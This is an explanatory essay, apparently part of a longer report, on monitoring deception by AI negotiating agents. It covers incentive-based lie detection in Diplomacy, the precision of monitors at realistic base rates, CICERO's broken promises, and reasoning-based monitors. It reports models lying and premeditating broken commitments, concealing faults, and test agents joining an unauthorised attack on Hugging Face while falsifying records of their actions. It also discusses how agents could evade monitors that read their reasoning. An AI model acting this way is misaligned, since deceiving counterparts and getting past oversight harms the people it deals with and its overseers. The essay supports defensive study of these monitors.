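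Call the sender of a proposal j and the recipient i. The sender asks the recipient to make the move â_i and promises to make the move â_j in return. Without the hats, a_i is what the recipient would otherwise have done, and a_j is what the sender might do instead of keeping its promise. CTRL-D calculates three quantities:

Bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

Switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

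Edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

Bait is what the recipient gains by agreeing if the sender keeps its word. Switch is what the recipient loses if it agrees and the sender breaks its word. Edge is what a sender that plans to break its word gains by getting the recipient to agree.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to move its army out of Venice to fight France, and promises to keep its own army in neighbouring Trieste. Italy would otherwise have stayed in Venice. Austria could use the opportunity to attack. With invented values, the four possible outcomes are:

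| Italy's army | Austria's army | Value to Italy | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves Venice | Stays in Trieste | 6 | 5 |
| Stays in Venice | Stays in Trieste | 5 | 4 |
| Leaves Venice | Attacks Venice | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in Venice | Attacks Venice | 5 | 4 |

Italy has a little to gain from the offer (Bait is 6 − 5 = 1) and a lot to lose if Austria is lying (Switch is 6 − 3 = 3). A lying Austria would do much better if Italy believed it (Edge is 7 − 4 = 3). CTRL-D associates this pattern with deception.

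None of the three formulas compares the 7 that Austria gets by attacking an empty Venice with the 5 it gets by keeping its promise. If keeping the promise were worth 8, perhaps because Austria needs its army in Trieste for something else, Bait, Switch and Edge would not change, but Austria would have no reason to attack. CTRL-D can account for this only through its choice of a_j, the alternative move it predicts Austria might make. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison directly with its "deception incentive", which is the best payoff available to a player minus the payoff for honouring its announcement, assuming everyone else does as they announced. It would be 2 in the original example and 0 in the altered one.

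CTRL-D feeds its three quantities and a numerical summary of the message's wording into a small neural network, rather than applying a fixed threshold to the quantities. The network learns from labelled examples which combinations tend to indicate a lie. CTRL-D's results therefore can't be credited to the incentives alone.

### One false alarm against 412

The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from the games whose players had labelled their own lies. Eighty of the messages were lies. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages and was right about 19 of them, a precision of 95% and a recall of 24%.

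CTRL-D's one mistake was flagging a message from Germany to Russia. Germany recommended an attack and promised not to interfere if Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy defending Sweden. CTRL-D correctly detected that Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but Germany kept its promise.

For comparison, the researchers asked a language model to judge the messages directly, given the board, the conversation and the orders that CICERO expected the sender to make. It flagged 45.5% of the messages, and only 9.5% of those were lies, which works out at 43 lies and 412 false alarms. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 36 lies. The model tended to treat any departure from CICERO's prediction as a sign of deceit, although a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves. A stricter version, which flagged a message only if at least half of the sender's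 expected orders conflicted with it, caught about five lies and raised about 29 false alarms.

The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about what current models can do. Stronger models have had mixed results on similar tasks. In *Looking Into The Past*, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge 2,384 messages that people had sent in Avalon, a game of hidden roles. Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.520 on single messages and 0.525 when it could also read the earlier conversation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of true messages judged true, so guessing scores 0.5. Clay and colleagues had trouble labelling the messages, so some of the errors may come from the labels.

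More recent models did better at a different task. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether monitors could recognise which of an agent's decisions users should be told about. In the best result, GLM-5.3 flagged 76% of the cases that warranted disclosure and 12% of those that didn't, after the researchers had grounded its judgements in evidence from the record. But on another set of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna worked from the raw record and flagged 90% of the cases that warranted disclosure and 88% of those that didn't. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), 83.3% of a negotiation monitor's alerts were right, but every negotiation was over a car with a hidden defect, so there were many real problems to flag.

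None of these tests ran a current frontier model on the same 1,000 messages. Such a model would probably beat Llama easily, since it would account for Diplomacy players changing their orders. But it would still need a way to tell a tempting promise from a false one. GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments about misbehaviour in negotiations between agents closely matched a human coder's, but it could compare the messages with the users' private instructions.

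Specialised software without CTRL-D's value function has made less progress on the Diplomacy lies. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) combined the wording of messages with features such as the players' scores. Its best program scored 0.60 on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for lies and for truthful messages. Calling every message truthful would score about 0.49. CTRL-D's results work out at about 0.67, but on a different sample with a higher share of lies.

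### When one message in a thousand is a lie

The 95% precision depends on how common lies are. If π is the share of messages that are lies, r is the recall and f is the share of honest messages that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In the test, π was 0.08, r was 19/80 and f was 1/920. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that test sets usually contain a far higher share of bad cases than monitors meet in use. Suppose that in a company's negotiations only one message in 1,000 is deceptive, and that the detectors' recall and false-alarm rates stay the same. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 would then be deceptive. If a person needs two minutes to review each alarm, the workload would be:

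| Detector | Lies caught | False alarms | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 24 | 109 | 18% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging directly | 54 | 44,738 | 0.1% | 1,493 |
| A monitor with GLM-5.3's most favourable rates | 76 | 11,988 | 0.6% | 402 |

The rates in the last row come from a different task, so the row only illustrates how much work a 12% false-alarm rate creates. Reviewers would read about 158 innocent messages for each deceptive one, and would probably start dismissing alarms without reading them properly.

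CTRL-D's row is probably too favourable, because its false-alarm rate is estimated from a single false alarm. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, which would lower precision to about 4%. A second test also suggests that the row is too favourable. The researchers ran CTRL-D on messages from a much larger collection of games, which had no lie labels, and had people compare the flagged promises with the senders' final orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages, and 72.7% of those flags were correct. That is a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.4%, which would give a precision of about 6% in the imaginary company. But the reviewers counted only deception visible in the orders, so some of the supposed false alarms may have been lies of another kind.

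A precision of 6% is much too low to justify accusing anyone, but it may be high enough for a warning. CTRL-D's designers wanted it to add "friction" by giving a player a reason to look again before accepting an offer. In the component negotiation, a warning could prompt the seller to ask for a written order before turning away another customer. An honest buyer would have very little trouble providing one.

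### Lies that contain no proposal

The designers also wrote that they aimed for high recall, yet CTRL-D missed 61 of the 80 lies. Forty-one of those contained no proposal that the software could extract. The researchers corrected the software's reading of the other 20 by hand, which raised the number of lies caught from 19 to 24. Even if CTRL-D had judged every proposal perfectly, it would have caught at most 39 lies, unless it had detected others from their wording.

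Many lies in Diplomacy are vague or trivial. The researchers sorted all 842 lies in the collection by keyword, and more than half fitted none of their categories. Players lied by writing "I am a bit new at this stuff, sorry" or "I'm not sure yet. Lots to think about." Other players lied by offering friendship. These messages can help set up an attack, but they don't commit the sender to a move that anyone could check.

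The 2024 software had the same weakness. In one game, Turkey proposed an alliance and Italy answered that it was "open to working with you against austria!" Italy was deceiving Turkey, but the software could not flag this because Italy hadn't promised a particular move.

Checking words against actions would also miss the component buyer's original message. It contains no price or order, and the only thing the buyer says it wants to do is see how others have approached their sourcing, so whatever the buyer does next will be consistent with it. Polite vagueness is therefore the method's weak point. In Milkowski and Weninger's Among Us games, agents deceived mainly by equivocating rather than lying outright.

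Newer models differ in how often their deception includes statements that such a detector could check. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and the others don't. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 deceived the others mostly by proposing the deadly room, which they did in 90% and 82% of their runs as the informed agent. A detector could extract those proposals. Grok 4.6 was just as deceptive overall, but in 69% of its runs it stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the room. When it stayed silent, there was no statement to check.

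A deceiver who needs the other side to take a specific risk, though, will usually have to promise something specific. Italy can't safely send its army west just because it was told "Let's be friends", and a seller is unlikely to turn away another customer because a buyer is "confident we can find a figure". Checking words against actions should therefore work better on false promises than on veiled threats, which can bring the price down without committing the buyer to anything.

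### Was CICERO honest?

CICERO has been the subject of an argument about broken promises. In 2022, Meta's researchers described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" and said it would "never intentionally backstab". They had trained it on a selection of truthful human messages and taught it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) found counterexamples in the published transcripts. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. After a ten-minute outage, CICERO told another player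 that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues chose these cases because they were deceptive, so the cases disprove "never" but don't show how often CICERO deceived people. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often players broke commitments in 24 games that mixed CICERO with people, who knew a program was taking part. Their software compared each promised move with the sender's final orders and recorded a broken commitment if the move was missing. By this count, people broke a commitment in 1.5% of their messages to one another and 1.2% of their messages to CICERO. CICERO did so in 0.76% of its messages to people.

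The players had the opposite impression. They suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, but only 7.1% of those from other people. They also identified only five of 45 messages that other people had labelled as lies when sending them.

The software's counts are rough, since only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real and it found 71% of those that existed. If it misread CICERO and people about equally often, CICERO still broke fewer commitments per message. But most messages contain no promises, so a low rate per message doesn't show that a player keeps its promises. A player that sent 200 harmless messages and one false assurance about the North Sea would have a rate of about 0.5%. CICERO, which won 20 of the 24 games, may have been more honest than its human opponents on average and still have deceived England when it mattered.

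### Promises that newer models break

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) measured broken promises as a share of promises rather than of messages. Its players, unlike CICERO, were general-purpose language models with no special training for the game. The study tracked four models from 2025, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o found the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them.

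| Share of promises broken | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

A defence promise is typically a non-aggression pact, and a support promise offers help with another player's move. Overall, average rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini to 51.2% for Kimi. Almost half of Kimi's promises were about joint attacks, while Qwen and Gemini most often promised to stay out of other players' conflicts.

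Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic cost of their promises, because they broke the ones that would have restricted them most. Forgetting and mistakes could also explain the pattern in the table. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires exactly the right order. A model that forgot all its promises would therefore keep most promises of neutrality and break most promises of support. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders were a common problem. The models also wrote themselves a summary after each round of talks, with a warning that they wouldn't see the full conversation when choosing orders. A useful baseline would be how often the orders of a model that had not negotiated happened to fit the same promises.

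The judging adds further doubt. Three runs of GPT-4o on 50 messages agreed moderately (kappa of 0.5), but this measures only the model's consistency with itself. The judge's instructions in the 2025 version of *Democratizing Diplomacy* also count "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit promises, so a player who suggests an attack and then decides against it has broken a promise.

The count can also miss betrayals, because it covers only the next set of orders. In a game that Duffy and colleagues describe, Kimi K2, playing France, demanded in autumn 1906 that Italy pull back two armies. It offered peace if Italy complied and threatened "a French boot on your throat" if it didn't. Italy complied, but France invaded in spring 1908, which a check of the autumn 1906 orders would not have caught.

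Later models have also acted against their stated intentions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on simulated nuclear crises in which models declared an action each turn before choosing one. Their actions matched their declarations about 70% of the time, with Claude and GPT-5.2 at 72–75% and Gemini at 50%. But Claude was reliable at low levels of escalation and deceptive at high ones, and in one scenario with a deadline, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then exploited it. An overseer that trusted an agent because of its past record would have been most vulnerable to deception when the stakes were highest.

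### A lie or a change of plan?

A broken promise is a lie only if the speaker didn't mean to keep it when making it. Suppose that on Tuesday the component buyer promises to order 1,000 units on Friday if the seller holds its price at $102. The seller does so, but no order arrives. Several stories would fit:

| What happened | How to classify it | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer had signed with another supplier on Monday | A lie | Monday's contract |
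| Another supplier cut its price on Thursday, and the buyer told the seller at once | A change of plan | The new quote and the message to the seller |
| Another supplier cut its price on Thursday, and the buyer said nothing | A change of plan that the buyer concealed | The new quote, with no message to the seller |
| The agent had no authority to order 1,000 units | An empty promise | The agent's permissions |

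Park and colleagues used timing in this way to show that CICERO didn't change its mind after making its promise to England, because it had already agreed on the invasion with Germany. They could establish this because they could read both conversations. England could see only its own, just as the seller can't see the contract the buyer signed on Monday.

Wongkamjan and colleagues count a concealed change of plan as deception even if the original promise was sincere. In their example, Germany agrees to move to Sweden, then goes to Denmark to defend itself against France without telling England, so England may still send its fleet to help. Similarly, from Thursday onwards, a sincere promise that the buyer has silently dropped harms the seller as much as a lie. The remedies differ, however, because a rule that agents must report changes of plan would help a seller dealing with an honest buyer,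 but not one whose buyer never intended to order.

Agents make empty promises in ways that people seldom do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines replies that rely on an ability the agent lacks, including promises to act later when the agent will no longer be running. A buyer's agent might write "I'll confirm on Friday" although its session ends on Tuesday. The sentence is standard business courtesy, and the model may not intend to mislead, but the seller will wait for a confirmation that can't come.

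Intentions are hard to establish even in simple games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, researchers wrote announcements on behalf of nine models, which then chose a different action from the announced one in 56.6% of scenarios. Because the models hadn't written the announcements, they had not lied in making them. Another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures and scored it on a scale from no mention of the announcement, through neutral phrases such as "changing mind", to open talk of lying or strategy. For most of the models, the reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise. In a later study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents made their own announcements, and most departures were already in their private plans.

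Comparing words with conduct can also miss a lie. Suppose the buyer intended on Tuesday to order from another supplier and made its promise only to keep the seller's price available. On Thursday the other supplier runs out of stock, so the buyer orders from the seller after all, and the monitor records a kept promise.

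## Does an agent's private reasoning settle what it meant?

When a buyer agent keeps a promise it never meant to keep, its private reasoning might still expose the lie. If it wrote "Promise the order to hold the price, then sign with the other supplier" before making the promise, an overseer could tell that it intended to break it at the time.

Reasoning could also help with the buyer's earlier hint about seeing how others have approached their sourcing, depending on what the agent wrote. Three invented notes show the range:

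| Note before the message | What an overseer could conclude | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "There's no second supplier, but hinting at one may bring the price down." | The buyer meant a threat and was bluffing | Whether it was right that no other supplier exists |
| "Ask what other firms pay, so we can justify $95." | The buyer probably meant benchmarks | Whether it also expected the seller to hear a threat |
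| "Keep it warm. No new figure yet." | The buyer was holding its price | Whether it meant to threaten anyone |

The manufacturer already knows its agent's price limit and its own suppliers, so the notes are most useful for learning why the agent chose its words, because company records seldom show this.

### A car with a failing transmission

*Thinking Out Loud* describes an attempt to use a seller's reasoning while the negotiation is still going on. Two agents haggled over a 2016 Nissan Altima. The asking price was $12,600, and a standard price guide valued the car at $10,990 to $12,540. Only the seller knew that the transmission was failing and might need a $6,000 replacement within months. Its instructions were not to reveal the fault or any symptoms.

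A third agent, a small Qwen model, acted as the monitor. It read each of the seller's messages together with the reasoning behind it, and warned the buyer if the message concealed or contradicted something important. In one case, the seller noted in its reasoning that a shudder was "temporarily masked and not documented", but told the buyer that the car "runs perfectly with no mechanical issues". The buyer could not have noticed this contradiction from the message alone.

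The researchers ran 100 trials in each condition. Monitoring made the most difference when a mid-sized Qwen model was buying from a much larger one:

| | No monitor | Monitor, seller not told | Monitor, seller told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller made a deal | about 92 | 59 | 44 |
| They made no deal | about 8 | 41 | 56 |
| Alerts | none | 103 | 109 |

Telling the seller about the monitor reduced its sales but not the number of alerts. Some sellers that knew about the monitor eventually admitted to lying when they couldn't find another way to close the deal.

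The overall precision of 83.3% comes from a check of 60 alerts, 20 for each seller model. The monitor was right about 19 of the alerts for Kimi K2.6, 18 for the large Qwen model and 13 for the smallest seller, which sometimes got confused about its role. Correcting roughly for these false alarms narrows the gap between the smallest seller and the large Qwen model against the same small buyer, from 179 alerts versus 108 to about 116 versus 97. The researchers suspect that the monitor also missed some of the large model's deception because that model's reasoning was longer.

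They could not confirm this because they didn't check the messages that raised no alert. A seller could send up to five messages in a negotiation, so the 103 alerts may have come from as many as 500 messages, and nobody knows how much deception the rest contained. The 109 alerts for sellers that knew about the monitor are hard to interpret for the same reason. Those sellers may have concealed the fault as often as before, or more often but less detectably.

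Because the instructions required concealment, the experiment can't show how often sellers would deceive without them. Every car was also faulty, so refusing the asking price was always a sensible response to an alert. The results therefore don't show how many good deals false alarms would spoil.

The researchers did not test a monitor that read only the messages, so they can't say how much of the benefit came from reading the reasoning. A general warning that sellers often hide faults might also have put off some buyers. The alerts did not always help. Even with the monitor running, the smallest model accepted a deal more than half the time when buying from the large one, and many monitored sales closed well above a fair price.

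### Plans, announcements and silence

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues asked agents for their plans instead of relying on what they wrote unprompted. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent privately stated what it planned to do and say, made a public announcement, received the others' announcements and then chose an action.

An agent committed "promise deception" if its announcement differed from its planned action, and broke its commitment if its final action differed from its announcement. Shi and colleagues then calculated how many of the broken commitments were premeditated:

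premeditation rate = broken commitments that followed promise deception / all broken commitments

In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. If a diner privately plans to order the expensive dish, announces the cheap one and then follows its plan, the deception is premeditated. If it planned and announced the cheap dish but switched at the last moment, the deviation was impulsive. GPT-5.2 broke its commitment 96.7% of the time in this game, and it had nearly always planned to do so in its private reasoning.

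GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in a game where at least one player must bear a cost or everyone loses. Only 4.5% of its broken commitments there were premeditated, so a reader who had concluded from the restaurant game that it plans its lies would usually have been wrong. An agent in this game may sincerely offer to bear the cost, then reconsider after hearing another agent offer.

Even a premeditated false announcement may not be an attempt to exploit anyone. In the restaurant game, groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents broke their commitments as often as groups of GPT-5.2 agents, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 points each, while the GPT-5.2 agents, which all ordered the expensive dish, earned 2.00.

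The method may have encouraged planned deception. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests the two could differ. The final prompt then reminded the agent of its plan, and this may have made the agent more likely to follow it.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, tested whether such results reflected the agents or the method. They placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation. The agents had goals from a story and could write freely or stay silent, and no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Deception still appeared in 28.65% of messages among agents with fully aligned goals and in 21.65% among competing agents.

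The low figure for competitors is misleading because they communicated less and hoarded resources. Suppose that over 100 rounds an aligned agent sends 100 messages and a competitor sends 40. At the measured rates, about 29 of the aligned agent's messages and nine of the competitor's would be deceptive, so the competitor would look more honest partly because it sent fewer messages.

Competitors also planned more often than aligned agents. They had about four premeditated rounds for every impulsive one, while aligned agents had about one for every four. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, no message was deceptive. The agents had planned to withhold something and left it out of their messages.

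*When Agents Lie* could not have detected planned withholding of information. Every agent had to announce an action, so a planned deception had to be a false announcement, and the premeditation rate counted only rounds in which an agent did not take the action it had announced. The simulation, by contrast, counted planned withholding as premeditated deception even when every message was true.

The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. *When Agents Lie* prompted its agents to maximise their own outcomes, so it is fairer to compare them with the competitors in the simulation, who also mostly planned their deception. The new finding is that aligned agents often deceive without planning to. Some false messages from agents that planned no deception might be mistakes, such as a careless claim about how much food was left.

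A monitor that labels messages one at a time would miss an agent's decision to withhold information. For example, an agent buying components might decide not to mention that its only other supplier has closed, and then write three truthful messages about delivery dates. That decision might appear in the buyer's reasoning, but it wouldn't appear in the messages.

### Speaking in confidence

An overseer could also ask its own agent for a confidential opinion. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had pairs of agents discuss a promotion, a political endorsement or the submission of a research paper. Before each public statement, the agent gave its position in a response that the prompt described as confidential. Neither agent was shown this response afterwards, so it could not affect the public statement.

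With no added pressure, the studied agent's public and confidential positions differed 2.8% of the time. When the prompt gave the agent something to lose by disagreeing with the other agent, or something to gain by agreeing, they differed 39.9% of the time. Background that supported the agent's own role had no such effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the change. In one promotion case, the agent wrote confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee", partly out of regard for its sponsor, although it still found the evidence for promotion insufficient.

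The models varied widely. When the two agents' shared history favoured agreement, the positions differed in 92% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses and 9.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's. A small supplier that depends on one customer might therefore learn a lot or almost nothing from asking its agent in confidence whether a price is really acceptable, depending on the model it uses.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the confidential answer as the model's true belief. The answer is also text written for an audience, and a model trained on many human confidences may produce a frank-sounding one when prompted to. The supplier could check by asking the agent again on behalf of its auditor. If the agent gave a third answer, the supplier would know that the agent's position depends on who is asking, but wouldn't know which answer would guide its next offer.

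### Why did 700 agents join an attack?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three investigators learned from six days at OpenAI. Two work for the independent evaluator METR and the third for the safety group Redwood Research. To infer the agents' motives, they had the messages and the records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the agents' raw reasoning.

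Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark scored them, although stealing answers to their tasks was the more obvious motive. They had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scoring program in 97 cases and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so at least 86 agents showed both. When the model had to pick a main motive, it chose the scoring program for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues add that the two motives were often hard to separate.

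The messages and the agents' circumstances support the same conclusion. Before the attack, most of the work on the board was aimed at fooling the scoring program. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had also worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way.

The agents were wrong, because OpenAI had not used such a scorer. They could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. A monitor that judged them by their real incentives, much as lie detectors for Diplomacy do, would have found no reason for them to study the scorer. Their reasoning and messages revealed the false belief that explained their behaviour.

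One exchange on the board resembles a negotiation over a promise. An agent had agreed to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. A reader could not tell from the messages alone whether the first agent was preparing or backing out. Its private reasoning shows real hesitation. It wrote "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but also "continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have gone ahead.

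The evidence is stronger for what the agents knew than for why they acted. In the runs the investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server". The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test.

The motives are less certain, partly because Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of their analysis, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In about 7% of the runs, agents had falsified some records of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed subtler forgeries.

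The investigators also couldn't run the main model themselves. Otherwise, they could have put it in the same situation, told it that nobody would read its transcript, and counted how often it still joined the attack. A large drop would have been good evidence that the worry about the scorer caused the behaviour.

The agents' reasoning deserves some trust in this case. They put a lot of effort into altering the records of what they had done but didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read that too. In Jervis's terms, their reasoning was closer to an index than a signal, because they weren't writing it to impress a reader. It would be somewhat weaker evidence if agents came to expect readers.

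### What the reasoning leaves out

A written plan to bluff is strong evidence of a bluff, but the lack of a written plan is much weaker evidence against one. Suppose half of the buyers that hint at leaving are bluffing, and that bluffers say so in their reasoning 60% of the time while other buyers never do. If an overseer finds no mention of a bluff, the chance of one falls only from 50% to about 29% (0.2/0.7). If bluffers mention it just 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44% (0.4/0.9).

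Newer models may be moving towards the second case. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of an Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A polite hint about other suppliers takes far less reasoning than most of the problems used to test this ability, so an agent could easily produce one without writing down why.

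Even when a model isn't trying to fool a reader, its reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that what it writes is not what produced its action. *Thinking Out Loud* cites research suggesting that models have trouble controlling what they write in their reasoning, which is one argument for monitoring it. But a model could still write a plausible reason for a message it would have sent anyway. Shi and colleagues make the same point about the plans in *When Agents Lie*, and describe their premeditation rates as self-reported.

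The manufacturer can test a stated reason by changing it. If its agent writes "Other firms pay $95, so ask how they buy" before sending the hint, the manufacturer can replace that note with one saying that other firms pay $110 and let the agent continue. If the agent still sends the same hint in 20 out of 20 runs, what other firms pay probably had little effect on the hint.

Another source of evidence is the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing and producing text. Anthropic's team has found it practical to translate some of this activity into words, and the company already runs monitors based on such tools. But according to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, an overseer could use them to choose which negotiations to examine, but shouldn't treat a translation as proof of what an agent meant.

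In *Silent Dissent* (2026), debating agents first completed a statement alone and then saw their peers give a different answer. Each statement required an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying a country before naming its capital. In three of the four models, agents that publicly gave in to their peers still had a trace of their original intermediate step in their internal activity, though someone who read only the debate would have counted them as persuaded.

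When the researchers then strengthened that trace, two Qwen models returned to their original answers. Gemma did not, although its trace was about as easy to read. A tool can therefore detect a thought that has little influence on what the model does. If the tool found "no other supplier" in the buyer's internal activity while the buyer was writing its hint, the manufacturer would learn that the buyer was probably representing that fact, but not that it wanted the seller to believe the opposite.

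### Reasoning that the other side can't see

All of this evidence belongs to whoever runs the agent. The monitor in *Thinking Out Loud* protected the buyer by reading the seller's reasoning, but a real car dealer would have to agree to share it. A dealer with a faulty car has the least reason to agree. An honest dealer would probably refuse too, since the reasoning may include the lowest price it would take, so the buyer learns little from a refusal.

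Even if the dealer agreed, the buyer would need to know that the text was complete and came from the agent that sent the messages. The dealer could delete a paragraph about the transmission, or have another model write more innocent reasoning to fit the same messages.

Even complete and faithful reasoning shows only what the sender meant, and the receiver may have understood something else. When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent among four Claude agents in the restaurant game, it behaved as though their announcements were commitments, ordering the cheap dish when they announced it, while the Claude agents behaved as though announcements were not binding. When the Llama agent announced first, it averaged 0.02 points a round and the Claude agents averaged 2.62.

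The component seller could suffer in the same way. Suppose it feared losing the order and dropped its price from $104 to $102. Even if the buyer's reasoning shows beyond doubt that the buyer only wanted industry benchmarks, the seller has still given up $2 a unit in response to an unintended threat.

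## Can agents negotiate in a form that outsiders can check?

The manufacturer can read its own agent's reasoning, but the supplier sees only the messages. If agents had to state their moves in a fixed format, a supplier or a marketplace could check an offer or a promise without guessing at motives. Researchers were designing such formats in the 1990s, but they disagreed about what a label such as "inform" or "propose" should mean.

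### A label on every message

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, developed one of the main languages for agents. The sender labels each message with the kind of move it makes and writes the content in a formal notation. The final standard (FIPA, 2002) has 22 labels, including "request", "refuse", "call for proposal" and "propose". In one example, an agent calls for proposals to sell it 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10, and another proposes $5.

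FIPA defined the labels by what the sender believes and intends. An agent may "inform" another of a claim only if it believes the claim, wants the other agent to believe it, and doesn't think the other agent already knows whether it is true. An agent that "proposes" a sale tells the receiver that it will intend to make the sale once the receiver wants it to and the conditions hold.

These labels would clear up some polite refusals. "Unfortunately, we're not in a position to go below $104" could mean that the seller can't lower its price or that it won't. Under FIPA's definitions, a seller that believed a lower price was impossible would send "refuse", while one that didn't want the deal would send "reject proposal". Threats have no label of their own. A buyer that planned to leave unless the price fell would probably have to use "inform", the label FIPA also uses for ordinary reports, such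 as that it is raining.

The definitions suit honest cooperation better than bargaining. A negotiator who ends the talks by repeating "So the price is $98" breaks the third condition for informing, because the other side already knows the price. FIPA left cases where an agent might not want to be sincere outside the standard's scope. It also noted that negotiators may not fully intend their opening bids, since they may be willing to accept another price, and left this for a future extension.

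### Who can check a belief?

Suppose the seller's agent sends "refuse" although it could go down to $97. It has broken the rules, but the buyer could prove this only by showing what the agent believed. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could determine if an agent was following a language's rules. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, explained why this was a problem for FIPA's draft standard. Computer scientists can prove that a program meets a requirement, but nobody knew how to work out from a program what it believed or intended in FIPA's sense. The final standard still described this kind of testing as an unsolved problem.

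Wooldridge's own trial language relied on knowledge instead of belief. In his definition, a program knows something if it is true in every situation in which the program's internal state would be the same. Suppose a buyer's program sets a marker only when a rival supplier's quote arrives. Whenever the marker is set, the program knows that a quote has arrived. If a faulty connection could also set the marker, the program wouldn't know. Someone with the code can therefore check whether the program follows the rule, though an honest mistake also breaks it, since nobody can know something false. But a supplier won't normally have the buyer's code, and a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers rather than a few labelled markers.

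In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) raised the more basic objection that communication is public and beliefs are private, so a language for agents from different companies can't rest on beliefs alone. He added that even someone who knew every detail of an agent's construction couldn't say for certain what it believed. Reading a model's private reasoning doesn't settle what it believes either.

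### The life of a commitment

At an auction, a person who raises a hand has made a bid, whether or not they meant to. Singh wanted agents' messages to work the same way. On his account, if a buyer informs a seller that another supplier has quoted $96, the buyer takes on three public commitments: that the claim is true, that it believes the claim, and that it has grounds for making it. Singh conceded that agents in an open market can't safely tell whether another agent is sincere. But if the quote doesn't exist, the buyer has broken a commitment even if it was only mistaken.

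Promises are easier to follow. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, use the notation C(x, y, r, u) for a commitment by x to y that if r happens, u will happen too. Suppose the component buyer promises on Tuesday that if the seller holds its price at $102 until noon on Friday, the buyer will order 1,000 units by 5 p.m. that day:

C(buyer, seller, price held until noon on Friday, order by 5 p.m. on Friday)

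| What happens | State of the commitment | What the buyer owes |
|---|---|---|
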